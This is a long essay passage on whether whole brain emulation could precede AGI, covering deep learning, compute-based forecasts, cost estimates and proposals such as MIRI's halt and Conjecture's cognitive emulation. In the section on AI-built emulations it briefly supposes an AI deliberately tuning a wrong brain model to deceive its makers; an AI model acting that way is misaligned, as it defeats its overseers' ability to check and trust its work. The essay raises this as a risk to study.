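While neuroscientists were mapping the nervous systems of worms and flies, AI researchers learned to produce capable software that nobody knew how to write by hand. This took away the main advantage people had claimed for emulation. The Oxford roadmap had described emulation as a way to create intelligence without first understanding it, but from 2012 onward, machine learning offered the same advantage and needed data and computers instead of a brain scanner.

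### Abilities that nobody programmed

A neural network is a long calculation with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. During training, a computer gives the network an example, measures how far its output is from the right answer, and calculates which way to nudge each weight to reduce the error. It makes those changes and moves on to the next example. Engineers choose the network's layout and its data, but nobody chooses the individual weights. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, describes the product of training as "software you wouldn't otherwise know how to make".

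In 2012 a network called AlexNet, trained on about 1.2 million labeled photographs, won a yearly object-recognition contest by a wide margin. AlexNet didn't fit Hanson's comparison of designing an AI to writing a program and emulation to porting one. It learned to tell leopards from dogs by training on the photographs, without a programmer writing that ability or anyone copying it from an animal. It was the kind of "opaque" AI that a reader of Muehlhauser and Salamon's draft had thought possible.

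Networks like AlexNet owe less to neuroscience than it seems. Their layout goes back to ideas about the visual system, but djbinder notes in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* that they always applied the same weights to every part of an image, which is biologically implausible. Temporal-difference learning, another supposedly brainlike method, came from psychology and mathematics. Richard Sutton developed it nearly a decade before researchers found that recordings of dopamine neurons matched it.

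Hanson had expected a capable AI to need a huge stock of knowledge. The staff of Cyc were entering such knowledge by hand, while an emulation would inherit a lifetime of it from the person copied. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) built up its own knowledge of Go, starting with only the rules and playing 4.9 million games against itself, and became stronger than any human player. Go suited this method unusually well, because a computer can play it endlessly and always determine who won.

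Text was a much broader source. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, to predict the next word in a vast collection of writing. A network that does this well has to pick up grammar, facts and some reasoning, and GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and write simple programs without separate training for each. An AI company needs general competence, and the writing of millions of people contains a great deal of it, even though one person's diary can't determine the state of that person's brain. GPT-3 also undermined Hanson's method of projecting each subfield forward at its own pace, because a single training method now advanced many of them at once.

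The same year, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's prediction error *L* falls steadily as the computation *C* used in training grows, roughly as

L ∝ C<sup>−0.05</sup>

Ten times the computation reduces the error by about 11% (10<sup>−0.05</sup> ≈ 0.89). AI now had the "clear metric" that it had lacked according to the roadmap, and companies could improve their models fairly predictably by buying more chips.

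Hanson's economics had also given investors a reason to fund emulation, since nothing else could copy a skilled worker. From 2024, developers trained models to reason at length before answering, and the length of the software tasks that models could finish grew faster. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, reviews estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers' work. In April 2026, staff at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, estimated that AI sped up their coding about fourfold. The testing organization METR measured a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, but considered that too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less likely to join the study. Even if the low figure is right, companies already sell AI that helps programmers, whereas no emulation has done any paid work.

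In November 2026, DeepMind cofounder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%. He uses the term for a system that can do the ordinary mental tasks most people can. His forecast had changed little since a 2011 interview, when he gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028.

### The brain as a yardstick

Emulation aims to copy the brain. By 2020, AI forecasters were instead using the brain to estimate how much computing power AI would need.

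Carlsmith wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. He wanted to know how many arithmetic operations per second would be enough to do any mental task a brain can do, by whatever method. He compares this to estimating how many bricks a new bridge needs when the only existing bridge is made of steel. The existing bridge is useful evidence, but the new one doesn't have to copy its design.

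The method he trusted most counts signals between neurons. In one version, which he cites from the physicist Max Tegmark, 10<sup>11</sup> neurons each have 10<sup>4</sup> connections and fire about once a second. If each signal takes one operation, the brain's work comes to

10<sup>11</sup> × 10<sup>4</sup> × 1 = 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second

Carlsmith considered 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s plausible. He thought 10<sup>15</sup> was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and saw less than a 10% chance that a machine would need more than 10<sup>21</sup>. He called the science "very far from settled" and suspected that the experts he consulted leaned toward low figures. They included Sandberg, Hanson, Dalrymple and OpenWorm's Stephen Larson, so people known for their work on emulation helped inform his estimates.

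The 2008 roadmap had estimated that an emulation with detailed electrical activity would need 10<sup>22</sup> operations per second, ten million times Carlsmith's best guess of 10<sup>15</sup>. An emulation needs more because it has to track the state of every part of every neuron, whether or not it matters to the task. In 2020, about $100,000 worth of Nvidia's V100 chips could perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, though memory might still have been a problem. The emulation would have needed 25,000 copies of Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion. Someone who accepted both estimates would have concluded that computers were already fast enough to run a designed AI but far too slow for an emulation.

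Training an AI system takes far more computation than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of an image network that uses about 10<sup>10</sup> operations to classify a picture but took 10<sup>19</sup> to train. His colleague Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, therefore used estimates of the brain's computing power to work out how much computation it would take to *train* a transformative AI, meaning one that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She considered several comparisons, or "anchors", including a network with about the brain's computing power learning tasks that take seconds, hours or years, and all the computation that animal brains have performed over the course of evolution. She gave each anchor a weight, then projected when somebody could afford that much training. The method treats computing power as the key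 bottleneck, as Epoch AI explains in a guide to it, and does not require anyone to scan a brain.

Cotra's forecast, as reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Those dates now look late. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in February 2026, Scott Alexander blames the growth rate. Cotra expected effective computation, which combines bigger budgets, cheaper chips and better algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year. It actually grew about 10.7-fold. GPT-3 had taken about 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train, and Alexander describes the distance to be covered as twelve powers of ten. At a constant rate, crossing it would take

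12 ÷ log<sub>10</sub>(3.6) = 22 years

12 ÷ log<sub>10</sub>(10.7) = 12 years

Counting from 2020, that gives 2042 or 2032. Cotra's full model gives later dates, partly because she expected growth in spending to level off. Most of her error came from her estimate of how fast algorithms would improve. She based it mainly on a study of how quickly researchers had reduced the computation needed to match AlexNet, but progress on that old, easy task was a poor guide to progress on hard new ones. She had warned that she had done "very little research" on this input.

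Yudkowsky had rejected the method from the start, because he did not trust the anchors and expected new techniques to make the calculation irrelevant. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* agrees with him. More than 90% of the computation in the evolutionary anchor comes from nematodes, the group of worms that includes *C. elegans*, and the essay treats this as a sign that the exercise had lost touch with reality. Alexander replies that removing every anchor except the most sensible one, a brain-sized network working on tasks of hours to days, barely changes the result. But nobody can check whether that anchor is right until someone builds such an AI. It may also be too high. A comment on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, the 2022 post in which Cotra moved her median to 2040, points out that an animal can't easily get more data, because that would take a longer life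 or faster neurons. An AI company can get more data cheaply, so a network much smaller than a brain might do as well.

Forecasters now mostly compare AI with human work. METR measures the length of the tasks an AI can complete by how long they take people. The tasks behind its original figures mostly took people eight hours or less, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls for new ones because AI is advancing so fast. The newer methods haven't always shortened forecasts. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which uses METR's measure, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the project's previous model had.

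By mid-2026 the project's forecasters preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. If *u* is the speed-up, they assume that *u* − 1 doubles at a steady rate. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, estimated that *u* was 2, that *u* − 1 doubled every five months, and that a leading company would sooner lose its human programmers than its AI once *u* reached 20. That point is then

5 × log<sub>2</sub>[(20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)] = 21 months

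away, in about spring 2028. A colleague was more cautious and gave 60% by January 2030. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Neither depends on any estimate of the brain's computing power.

### Who expects AI first, and for what reasons

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom thought it fairly likely that AI would come first even if emulation research went quickly, because partial emulations could lead to brain-inspired AI before anyone completed a whole brain emulation. Paul Christiano gave much the same reason in the online discussion of the book that year. Neither based this argument on deep learning.

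Sandberg's timing model, also from 2014, predicts only when emulation will arrive, so it gives no reason to expect emulation before or after other forms of AGI. The introductory page *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* cites his median estimate of 2064 and stresses that the date of AGI is also uncertain, with some researchers expecting it before 2030 and others not for more than a century.

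In 2021, Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives, wrote about Cotra's method on his blog, Cold Takes. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, he said it gave the most informative forecast he knew of for AI that could automate nearly all the work behind scientific progress. He later explained in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that he valued it for setting limits on when such AI might arrive. The method leaves out emulation, so using it means assuming, without a stated reason, that trained AI will come first.

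Yudkowsky said he expected AI early because people would be working hard on new methods. If deep learning was going to succeed only in the 2050s, he argued, somebody would probably find something faster before then. This argument concerns only the date of AI, not emulation. Yudkowsky has offered few numbers, though Alexander could point to Yudkowsky's bet with the economist Bryan Caplan, at even odds on 2030.

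People who compare the two technologies directly tend to cite physical obstacles. Max Schons, a coauthor of the 2025 survey by Zanichelli and colleagues, wrote in the Asimov Press essay that AI would greatly speed up parts of emulation research but not every step, because work on brain tissue can go no faster than the chemistry allows. In a 2026 memo, djbinder agreed, expected AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten, and concluded that there was "essentially no overlap" between the likely dates for AGI and emulation. djbinder added that everyone who had thought about the matter seemed to believe this, but this is overstated, because Hanson still gave emulation a slight lead a few years earlier.

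Even Eth, who would prefer emulation to come first, thinks it very unlikely. In a comment that appears to be his on the prediction market *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?*, he put the chance at around 3%, with most of that coming from futures in which every kind of AGI takes a long time. He guessed there was about a 1% chance that emulation would arrive both first and by 2053.

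A larger group has answered the question on Metaculus, a site where people publish probabilities and earn points for accuracy. *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016) had attracted 434 forecasters by October 2025, and their combined forecast was 1%. To count, the emulated person must be functioning, lasting and sane. If neither emulation nor another human-level AI exists by 2060, the question has no winner. The 1% therefore excludes the slower scenarios that account for most of Eth's 3%, so the two estimates are closer than they look. The site doesn't report the forecasters' reasons, and because their points depend on an event decades away, they have little incentive to think hard about the difference between 1% and 3%.

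### Whether enough time remains

Premise 4, that enough time remains for emulation research to matter, depends on when both technologies arrive. Schons guessed that a first human emulation might cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive by the late 2040s, if someone first emulates a brain with under a million neurons. He allowed for an error of 20 to 50 years. According to djbinder, this date is for a generic brain that can't learn, which would not be enough for the safety case. The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) was November 2073.

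The table shows how many times faster research would have to go, starting at the end of 2026, for emulation to arrive at the same time as AGI. Without the speedup, emulation is assumed to arrive in 2048 or 2073.

| AGI arrives in | Speed-up needed if emulation is due in 2048 | Speed-up needed if emulation is due in 2073 |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 11 times | 24 times |
| 2033 | 3.1 times | 6.7 times |
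| 2046 | 1.1 times | 2.4 times |

The middle row falls within djbinder's most likely range for AGI, and the last is at its outer limit. Money alone probably couldn't produce even a threefold speed-up in seven years. Spending on emulation is in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. A billion dollars would be a huge increase, but a field of a few hundred people would need years to hire, train and build laboratories, so djbinder expects "basically no useful impact" if AGI is less than five years away.

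Emulation might instead arrive soon after AGI and with its help. An extremely capable AI could design the experiments and trace the neurons, but it would still have to wait one to three months for each batch of cultured neurons to mature. djbinder estimates that learning how neurons change over time would take 3 to 12 months, testing the method on mice another two to four, and scanning a human brain two to four more. These stages mostly have to follow one another, so the work would take at least roughly six months and more likely over a year. That assumes somebody wants to spend about $10 billion on it. Metaculus forecasters seem to doubt that anyone will, or to think the work is much harder, since they also give a 1% chance on a question by will_aldred (2024) about whether human mind uploading will have happened within five years of AGI.

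Research done now would save little of that time. djbinder estimates that all the emulation research done before AGI would bring emulation forward by half a month if AGI arrives in three years, and by three months if it arrives in 20. Premise 4 is therefore false on most current forecasts. It can still hold for someone who expects AGI to take two decades or more, or expects governments to halt AI development for a long time.

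### Testing the causes by date

AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in the autumn of 2012. The workshop that advised against hastening emulation had met a year earlier, so deep learning can't explain that advice. The participants' reasons were spillover and the loss of time to prepare, and both would have applied even if AlexNet had failed. Bostrom's worry about a second transition also doesn't depend on how the AI is built. The hope that emulation would come first had therefore lost important supporters before machine learning had produced many impressive results.

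The forecast changed later. It had never had a majority in any of the surveys, but in January 2011 a quarter of those who answered FHI's question still named emulation as the likeliest form of the first human-level machine. To see what reduced that to about 1%, it helps to look at the expected dates separately:

| Forecast | Emulation | Human-level or transformative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's survey, 2012–2013 | | 2040 |
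| Sandberg, 2014 | 2064 | |
| Cotra, 2020 | | 2052 |
| Cotra, 2022 | | 2040 |
| Schons, 2025 | late 2040s | |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | 2073 | |
| Cotra's method with measured growth rates | | about 2030 |

The last row comes from John Crox, who replaced the growth rates in Tom Davidson's 2023 version of Cotra's model with measured ones, which moved the median from 2043 to 2030. Small differences between these forecasts mean little, because they come from different people and use different definitions. But after 2020 the AI dates moved about two decades earlier, while the emulation dates show no clear trend. Deep learning can explain most of this widening gap. Slow progress on worms and flies made some readers, such as Jeff Kaufman, pessimistic about emulation, but it can't explain most of the gap, because specialists' dates for emulation have not moved steadily later.

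Somewhat surprisingly, emulation-first lost much of its support before AI forecasts shortened sharply. Cotra's 2020 median was no earlier than that of the people surveyed in 2012 and 2013, despite AlexNet, AlphaGo Zero and the other successes of the 2010s. The sharp change came only once language models had become generally useful, and by then few supporters of emulation-first were left to change their minds in public.

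Money widened the gap further. According to djbinder, the world spends $100–200 billion a year on AI research and development, thousands of times what it spends on emulation. Most of that money came after deep learning had begun to work, so it is better understood as a way early successes led to later ones than as a separate cause. Funding for research on AI *risk* may have had its own effect. Alexander wrote in 2022 that Open Philanthropy probably had most of the money in the field, and its forecasts estimated when somebody could afford to train an AI. Anyone who learned about AI timelines from those reports saw the brain described as a number of operations per second.

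People who came to AI risk from machine learning may have contributed in a similar way, because they had little reason to know the emulation literature. Carlsmith and Cotra both trace their reports to discussions with the machine learning researcher Dario Amodei, later Anthropic's chief executive, and Cotra also credits Christiano. But no survey has compared the newcomers' views with those of earlier members, several of whom had turned away from emulation on their own.

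FHI's closure in April 2024 came too late to have caused the decline. Oxford had stopped it from hiring in 2020, but its best-known work on emulation, the roadmap and Sandberg's model, was at least six years old by then. The closure ended the one university institute where researchers had long studied emulation and AI risk together, which may partly explain why so few people have revisited the old arguments.

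### Whether spillover still matters

If AI is already far ahead, emulation research may no longer be able to speed it up much. This is djbinder's view. On a generous count, the memo credits neuroscience with 20% of AI's breakthroughs over the field's whole history, but with only about 5% over the past 15 years and almost none in the last five. Its average estimate for the future is 3%. A $100 million investment in emulation would be about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience, so it would bring AGI closer by

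0.03 × 0.07 × 365 = 0.8 days

The memo also considers a sudden discovery. Suppose deep learning stalls because it lacks some principle that can only be learned from the brain, and neuroscientists have a 20% chance per decade of finding it and bringing AGI five years closer. The expected gain is then one year per decade, or 10% instead of 3%, and the investment's share rises to about two and a half days. That share is equivalent to about a one in 700 chance of bringing AGI five years closer, with no effect otherwise.

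*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* supports the opposite answer, because it treats how little AI has drawn on neuroscience so far as a poor guide to the future. The Carboncopies Foundation, which advocates emulation, unintentionally supports this view by recommending emulation research partly as a hedge, in case AI turns out to need insights into how different parts of the brain work together. Insights valuable enough to justify the research would also be valuable enough to speed up AI.

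The right answer depends mostly on whether current AI methods keep working. If they lead to AGI within a few years, spillover from emulation will hardly matter, but emulation will also arrive too late to help. If they stall, emulation gets more time, but AI companies will start looking for new ideas in the research that emulation requires. Premise 4 is therefore most likely to be true in the futures where premise 3 is hardest to satisfy. A funder can learn little from an average of one day about those futures, which are the only ones where the money could have changed whether emulation or AGI arrives first.

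The danger also varies by project. One reply to *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* tentatively agrees that the field as a whole does harm, but makes an exception for mapping connectomes. Some mapping projects are among the work its writer is most enthusiastic about. The writer would rather judge each project by what people could learn from it and what it would let them build than by whether it counts as partial emulation.

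## Who still argues for emulation, and on what grounds

Almost nobody now expects emulation to arrive before AGI, but some people still want it and deal with the shortage of time in different ways. David Dalrymple, who had once tried to upload a worm, drew up a crash program to upload a human. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI would halt AI development first. Others expect AI to build the emulations, or would accept a machine that only resembles a person. Some researchers who map and model brains also mention AI safety, usually as one reason among several.

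### A crash program to upload a human

In 2023 the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes ambitious technologies, held a workshop on brain emulation. Dalrymple (2023) presented a plan there in *Rethinking uploading given 10 year AI timelines*. He said it was the first concrete plan he had seen that might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. That November he defended it in *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* (2023), a LessWrong dialogue with Anders Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart of MIRI and the organizer, who posts as jacobjacob.

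The organizer argued for uploading alignment researchers, the people working out how to give AI the goals its makers intend. Most safety plans try either to slow AI down or to make these researchers more productive. Uploading would leave them as they are and run them faster. OpenAI was then planning to automate the same work with AI, but the organizer argued that a copy of a trusted person might be safer than a language model.

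Dalrymple's technical argument starts with the fact that people can react in a fraction of a second, which is too little time for most chemicals to drift farther than the width of the gap at a synapse. Quick thinking must therefore depend on events at synapses or voltage changes across cell membranes. Proteins in the membranes control both, and Dalrymple expected there to be at least dozens of types that behave differently. A useful scan would have to show how densely each type covers each part of every neuron.

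In outline, the work would go like this:

1. Soak the brain tissue in a polymer that swells it to 11 times its size in each direction, so that light microscopes can make out synapses.
2. Attach fluorescent labels to the membrane proteins. Microscopes can distinguish only a few colors at once, so technicians would either wash out one set of labels and add the next, or join several colors into a tiny barcode.
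3. Grow organoids, small clumps of human brain tissue, and film their activity. Then slice and scan them, and train a program to predict the activity from the scan.
4. Scan a whole human brain with automated slicing and a vast number of microscopes.
5. Use the trained program to turn that scan into a working model.

When the organizer asked for a cost estimate, Dalrymple worked one out on the spot. A human brain and spinal cord fill about 1,400 cubic centimetres, and one microscope images about 10<sup>−14</sup> cubic metres a second:

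1,400 cm³ × 11³ ≈ 1.9 m³

1.9 m³ ÷ 10<sup>−14</sup> m³ per second = 1.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> microscope-seconds

Ten years contain about 3 × 10<sup>8</sup> seconds, so finishing in that time would take some 600,000 microscopes. At $200,000 each, they would cost $120 billion. The dialogue's estimate for the whole project is 15 years and about $500 billion. Mass production might make the microscopes much cheaper. If the price fell by a fifth with every doubling of output, the last microscopes would cost about 1.4% as much as the first.

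Scanning with X-rays from a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator, would be far cheaper. Dalrymple estimated that 300 X-ray beamlines could scan the brain in ten years for $3 billion. But X-ray scans show mostly shape and can distinguish very few labels, so they would be enough only if a synapse's size and cell type reveal which proteins it contains. To test that, researchers would have to develop the fluorescent barcodes anyway and compare the two kinds of scan on samples from every brain area.

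When asked what he would do first with $1 billion, Dalrymple said he would fund a separate team for each obstacle, a dedicated X-ray beamline and a few microscopes, and would also finish emulating the worm C. elegans.

The most damaging objection is that uploads might not be able to learn. The argument from speed applies only to quick thinking, whereas learning takes hours or days and physically changes the brain. Dalrymple agreed that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. As one commenter pointed out, a copy of a great physicist would know more string theory than GPT-4, but could not build on new results to write a groundbreaking paper.

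The organizer suggested that a copy of a mathematics olympiad medalist, made at the door of the exam room, might still solve the problems without forming any lasting memories. But the medalist had learned to solve them over months of practice, and nobody has had that practice with an unsolved problem in AI safety. Uploads that cannot learn would be enough only if people could split AI safety problems into short pieces for separate copies to solve, and Dalrymple was very unsure whether that is possible. He added that even uploads with working memories would not, in his view, save the world, which was part of why he was no longer pursuing uploading. By then he was working on a different plan at ARIA, a British government research agency.

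Steven Byrnes replied to the dialogue a day later with *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*. Sandberg and Thiergart also saw problems, but the plan remains the most detailed attempt to describe what finishing early would require.

### Halting AI until people are smarter

One commenter on Dalrymple's plan guessed that ordinary alignment researchers, given a hundred years, would settle on a plausible-sounding answer that didn't work, and everyone would die. Another thought a hundred years would be enough if the problem could be solved at all. The first view suggests a different reason for wanting emulation, to make the researchers smarter as well as faster.

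In a January strategy update, MIRI (2024) announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, with the aim of getting governments to agree to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans. The update says that Yudkowsky and Soares both think humanity should not attempt alignment at its present level of ability. They want people to pursue cognitive enhancement, "e.g., via uploading", and leave alignment to the smarter people it produces.

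Soares also argued that switching to emulation or enhancement could spare regulators a judgment they may be unable to make. If governments halt AI, regulators will someday have to decide whether it is safe to resume. Researchers could avoid that question by giving up on designed AI and working on emulation or enhancement, where the risks are far lower and success is easier to recognize. This is a good argument about finished emulations, since a regulator can talk to one and compare it with the original person. It is weaker about the research needed to build them, because regulators would still have to decide which brain research might help someone build a brain-inspired AI.

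A reader of the update disputed its main premise. The reader counted only 10 to 20 people who had tried original approaches to alignment, and said many of them shared the same assumptions. Physics, the reader argued, had looked stuck in the same way before Einstein published special relativity. If a few more independent thinkers could solve alignment within ten years, nobody would need to wait for enhanced ones.

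On the Effective Altruism Forum, another reader asked why people worried about AI should campaign for a halt instead of working on uploading directly. The reader's two possible answers were that uploading would take too long and that the AI available just before a halt might greatly speed up the work. But the reader thought people should start training as uploading researchers now, because a halt of only a few years would be wasted if nobody had trained beforehand. Others in the discussion doubted that uploads would be safe, since a kind person with superhuman abilities, living for millions of subjective years, might destroy humanity by accident. Another participant proposed copying many people and enhancing them slowly together, so that none got far ahead.

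Yudkowsky and Soares have since put more emphasis on biology. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, from the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recommends enhancing people through biotechnology and does not mention uploading. Their main worry about ordinary scientists is overconfidence. Humanity survived the alchemists' mistaken belief that they were close to making gold, but a mistake with superintelligence could kill everyone. People one or two steps beyond Einstein might notice when they were fooling themselves. They would also have ordinary human brains and emotions, and Yudkowsky and Soares think a well-designed institution could manage the remaining danger that these enhanced people might seize power.

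According to the supplement, enhancement cannot proceed alongside AI development. It is "not a plan for how not to die in 2028 or 2032", because even enhanced researchers would need years or decades. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, another page of the supplement, compares enhanced humans to cyborg horses built to race the first mass-market cars. A footnote also raises the spillover problem, that AI researchers might use half-understood findings about the brain before biologists could finish their work.

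Other writers treat emulation as one of several ways to amplify human intelligence. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* lists as advantages that researchers could inspect every part of an emulated brain, repeat a thought exactly and test small changes. But they would have to discover for themselves what makes a brain smarter, whereas genetic methods can start from what evolution has already done. In November 2025, tsvibt argued in *HIA and X-risk part 1* that amplifying human intelligence would probably reduce the risk of extinction, and gave as one reason that "Yudkowsky says so". Yudkowsky has also argued for human augmentation in an interview with the podcaster Daniel Faggella, *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*. Several of these endorsements therefore depend at least partly on Yudkowsky's judgment.

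### How long the pause would have to be

Let *A* be the year AGI would arrive without a pause, *E* the year emulation is ready, and *W* the number of years the emulations then need to make AI safe. The pause has to last at least

*E* + *W* − *A*

If emulation arrives in 2040, AGI would otherwise have come in 2028, and the time the emulations need (*W*) is zero, then AGI has to be delayed by 12 years. The next table also leaves out *W*. Its last column uses the median answer from MIRI's fall 2023 poll of its researchers, which was that AGI was nine years away.

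| Date for emulation | Pause if AGI is due in 2028 | Pause if AGI is due in 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| 2040, Dalrymple's target | 12 years | 8 years |
| 2048, for Schons's "late 2040s" | 20 years | 16 years |
| 2064, Sandberg's median | 36 years | 32 years |
| 2073, Metaculus median | 45 years | 41 years |

The first row is already optimistic. Dalrymple's project would take 15 years, and nobody has begun it. If it started in January 2027, it would end in January 2042, so the pause would have to last about 14 years. In the title of his 2023 talk, Dalrymple assumed AGI in ten years, or 2033. Even a project begun in 2023 would have finished five years after that, in 2038.

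More money could shorten the scanning. At the same price each, five times as many microscopes would cost $600 billion and finish ten years of imaging in two. Extra money would do much less to speed up the labels and the organoid experiments, which have to work before anyone knows what to scan.

The time the emulations would need is harder to guess. In a 2026 memo, djbinder estimates that current chips could run an emulation at no more than about five times human speed. If the emulations needed 20 subjective years to solve alignment, *W* would add four years at that speed. They would also need to be able to learn, which Dalrymple's emulations could not do.

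Enhancing embryos would probably not be quicker. Suppose AGI arrives in 2028, and the first genetically enhanced child is conceived in 2030, begins research at 25 and needs ten years to make AI safe. The research would end in about 2065, 37 years after AGI. Enhancing adults could save most of those decades, if anyone finds a way to do it.

The main objection to MIRI's position is that a halt might not last that long. The LessWrong essay *A path to human autonomy* predicts that even a government takeover of the leading AI laboratories would gain only two or three years. Large training runs are easy to notice, but research on better algorithms needs little equipment, so a complete ban would mean monitoring personal computers everywhere. The essay also warns that pausing only the large runs could backfire by sending talented engineers to look for better algorithms.

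Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that every other plan needs a halt too. Some people are working out how one might happen. *AI 2040: Plan A*, from the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's team, proposes that the United States and China agree to slow AI down. Kokotajlo presents it as a proposal, not a prediction, in a July 2026 interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

For a donor, the case for emulation research depends on how likely a long halt to AI development is. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a memo by djbinder, attributes nearly all the value of early research to one scenario, in which a global moratorium gives the technology time to mature and emulations then greatly reduce the risk. Since djbinder thinks both unlikely, he or she estimates that a $100 million investment would reduce existential risk by 0.003 percentage points per billion dollars, or about three chances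 in a million for the whole $100 million. Someone who thought a 20-year halt was likely could reasonably arrive at a much higher figure.

### Humanlike AI without a copied brain

Some proposals borrow the word "emulation", or the reasons for wanting emulation, but don't involve scanning anyone's brain. *Cognitive Emulation* set out a new main research direction for Conjecture, a London AI safety company. The aim was "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs", meaning systems whose makers could say in advance what those systems would be unable to do. The idea appeals because people have long experience of how other people think. If an AI worked through problems in steps a person could follow, its makers might be able to check the steps and predict where its abilities end.

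Conjecture's systems would be designed AI, restricted to reasoning that resembles a human's. They would not be whole brain emulations, because they would not start from a brain or carry over one person's memories or character. The argument that a copy of a decent person stays decent therefore does not apply to them, and their safety would depend entirely on whether those restrictions held.

Conjecture withheld most of the technical details of its proposal because other companies were racing to build more powerful AI. In the comments on *Cognitive Emulation*, one reader complained that the proposal had too little detail to evaluate and did not address most of the points that would decide whether it could work. Another took it to mean small AIs made of several cooperating parts. Readers also disagreed about whether the work could be finished in time. One expected it to take 10 to 15 years and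 ordinary machine learning to become catastrophically dangerous in about five. A more hopeful reader compared it to the race to sequence the human genome, in which a competitor with a new method started about seven years late and finished at roughly the same time.

A second approach is to train an AI to imitate a person. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* uses emulation as proof that a more capable agent can share a weaker one's goals, since a faster copy of someone would mostly want what that person wants. The post then explores how to create such an agent through learning instead of scanning. The biggest obstacle is that predicting a person can require modeling the world around them. If a woman is answering an email that the AI cannot see, the AI has to model whoever wrote it, and perhaps much else, to predict well what she will type next. It then becomes a powerful general predictor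 and no longer just an imitation of her. The post proposes training the AI in a carefully built environment where it can see everything that affects her, but nobody knows how hard that would be.

A model trained to imitate people might learn more from recordings of brain activity than from text. In *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, the organizer asked about training a large AI model to predict neural activity instead of the next word. Thiergart thought that models the size of GPT-4 or GPT-5 could probably do it, but that researchers would struggle to get enough good recordings. She also worried that training might produce a model that matched a brain's inputs and outputs but worked quite differently inside. Dalrymple considered this approach only slightly better than imitating words, because the model might still fail in new situations.

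*A path to human autonomy* goes further and proposes creating conscious "digital people", either built from scratch or uploaded. Governments would at first permit only obedient AI tools. The essay argues that someone will eventually build a dangerous self-improving AI, and that only beings able to copy and improve themselves could keep up with it. Digital people would need a head start, so the halt on AI would have to last until they had one. Under the proposal, they would at first stay in laboratories, partly because making them work would be slavery. The best argument against the proposal comes from the essay's own warning about competition, since digital people under pressure to stay ahead might edit away whatever made them human.

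### Emulations built by AI

Emulation could also be useful if it arrived after AGI. Salamon raised this possibility in her talk on emulation as a platform for safe AGI. In her scenario, a partly controlled AGI would build emulations, which would then build a more advanced AGI. This argument doesn't need premise 1, only an AI capable enough to finish the neuroscience and contained well enough that people can use its results.

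It may also be better to ask such an AI for an emulation than for a theory of alignment, because researchers cannot easily test whether a theory is right, but they can compare an emulated brain with recordings from the real one. However, the 2023 dialogue includes a warning that modelers could keep adjusting parameters until a wrong model fitted the data very well. An AI that wanted to deceive its makers could do that deliberately.

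The bigger difficulty is that an AI able to finish the job may be too dangerous to use. Yudkowsky and Soares make this argument against having AI solve alignment, and it applies here too. One reply is to use narrower AI for separate parts of the work. The dialogue ranks those parts by how soon AI could speed them up:

1. Tracing neurons through images, where deep learning had begun to help by 2017.
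2. Modeling a nervous system's activity from its wiring.
3. Steering microscopes so that they collect more information with less light or fewer electrons.
4. Designing the microscopes and the machines that prepare tissue.
5. Running the factories that build the microscopes, and repairing them when they fail.

The participants also thought it would be hard to automate physical experiments, or to work out what a failing model was missing. So narrow AI can take over the early items on the list quite safely. But by the last item, according to the dialogue, the AI would be close to a superintelligence that could maintain a fleet of robots without people.

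Holden Karnofsky brought the idea of AI-built emulation to a wider audience. His 2021 Cold Takes essay series, *Most Important Century*, describes how the ability to copy human minds could cause an explosion in productivity, and why "digital people" would change the world even more than that suggests. Karnofsky expected AI that automates science to make such technologies possible much sooner. He argued that this century could be extraordinarily important, not that anyone should hurry to build emulations, so he is better described as taking emulation seriously than as campaigning for it.

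AI tools are already speeding up brain mapping, although not evenly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for human proofreading. According to Asimov Press, a neuron-tracing tool from Google Research called PATHFINDER reduces the proofreading about 80-fold. Applied to Wellcome's figures, that gives

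low estimate: $200 million + ($7 billion ÷ 80) = about $290 million

high estimate: $300 million + ($21 billion ÷ 80) = about $560 million

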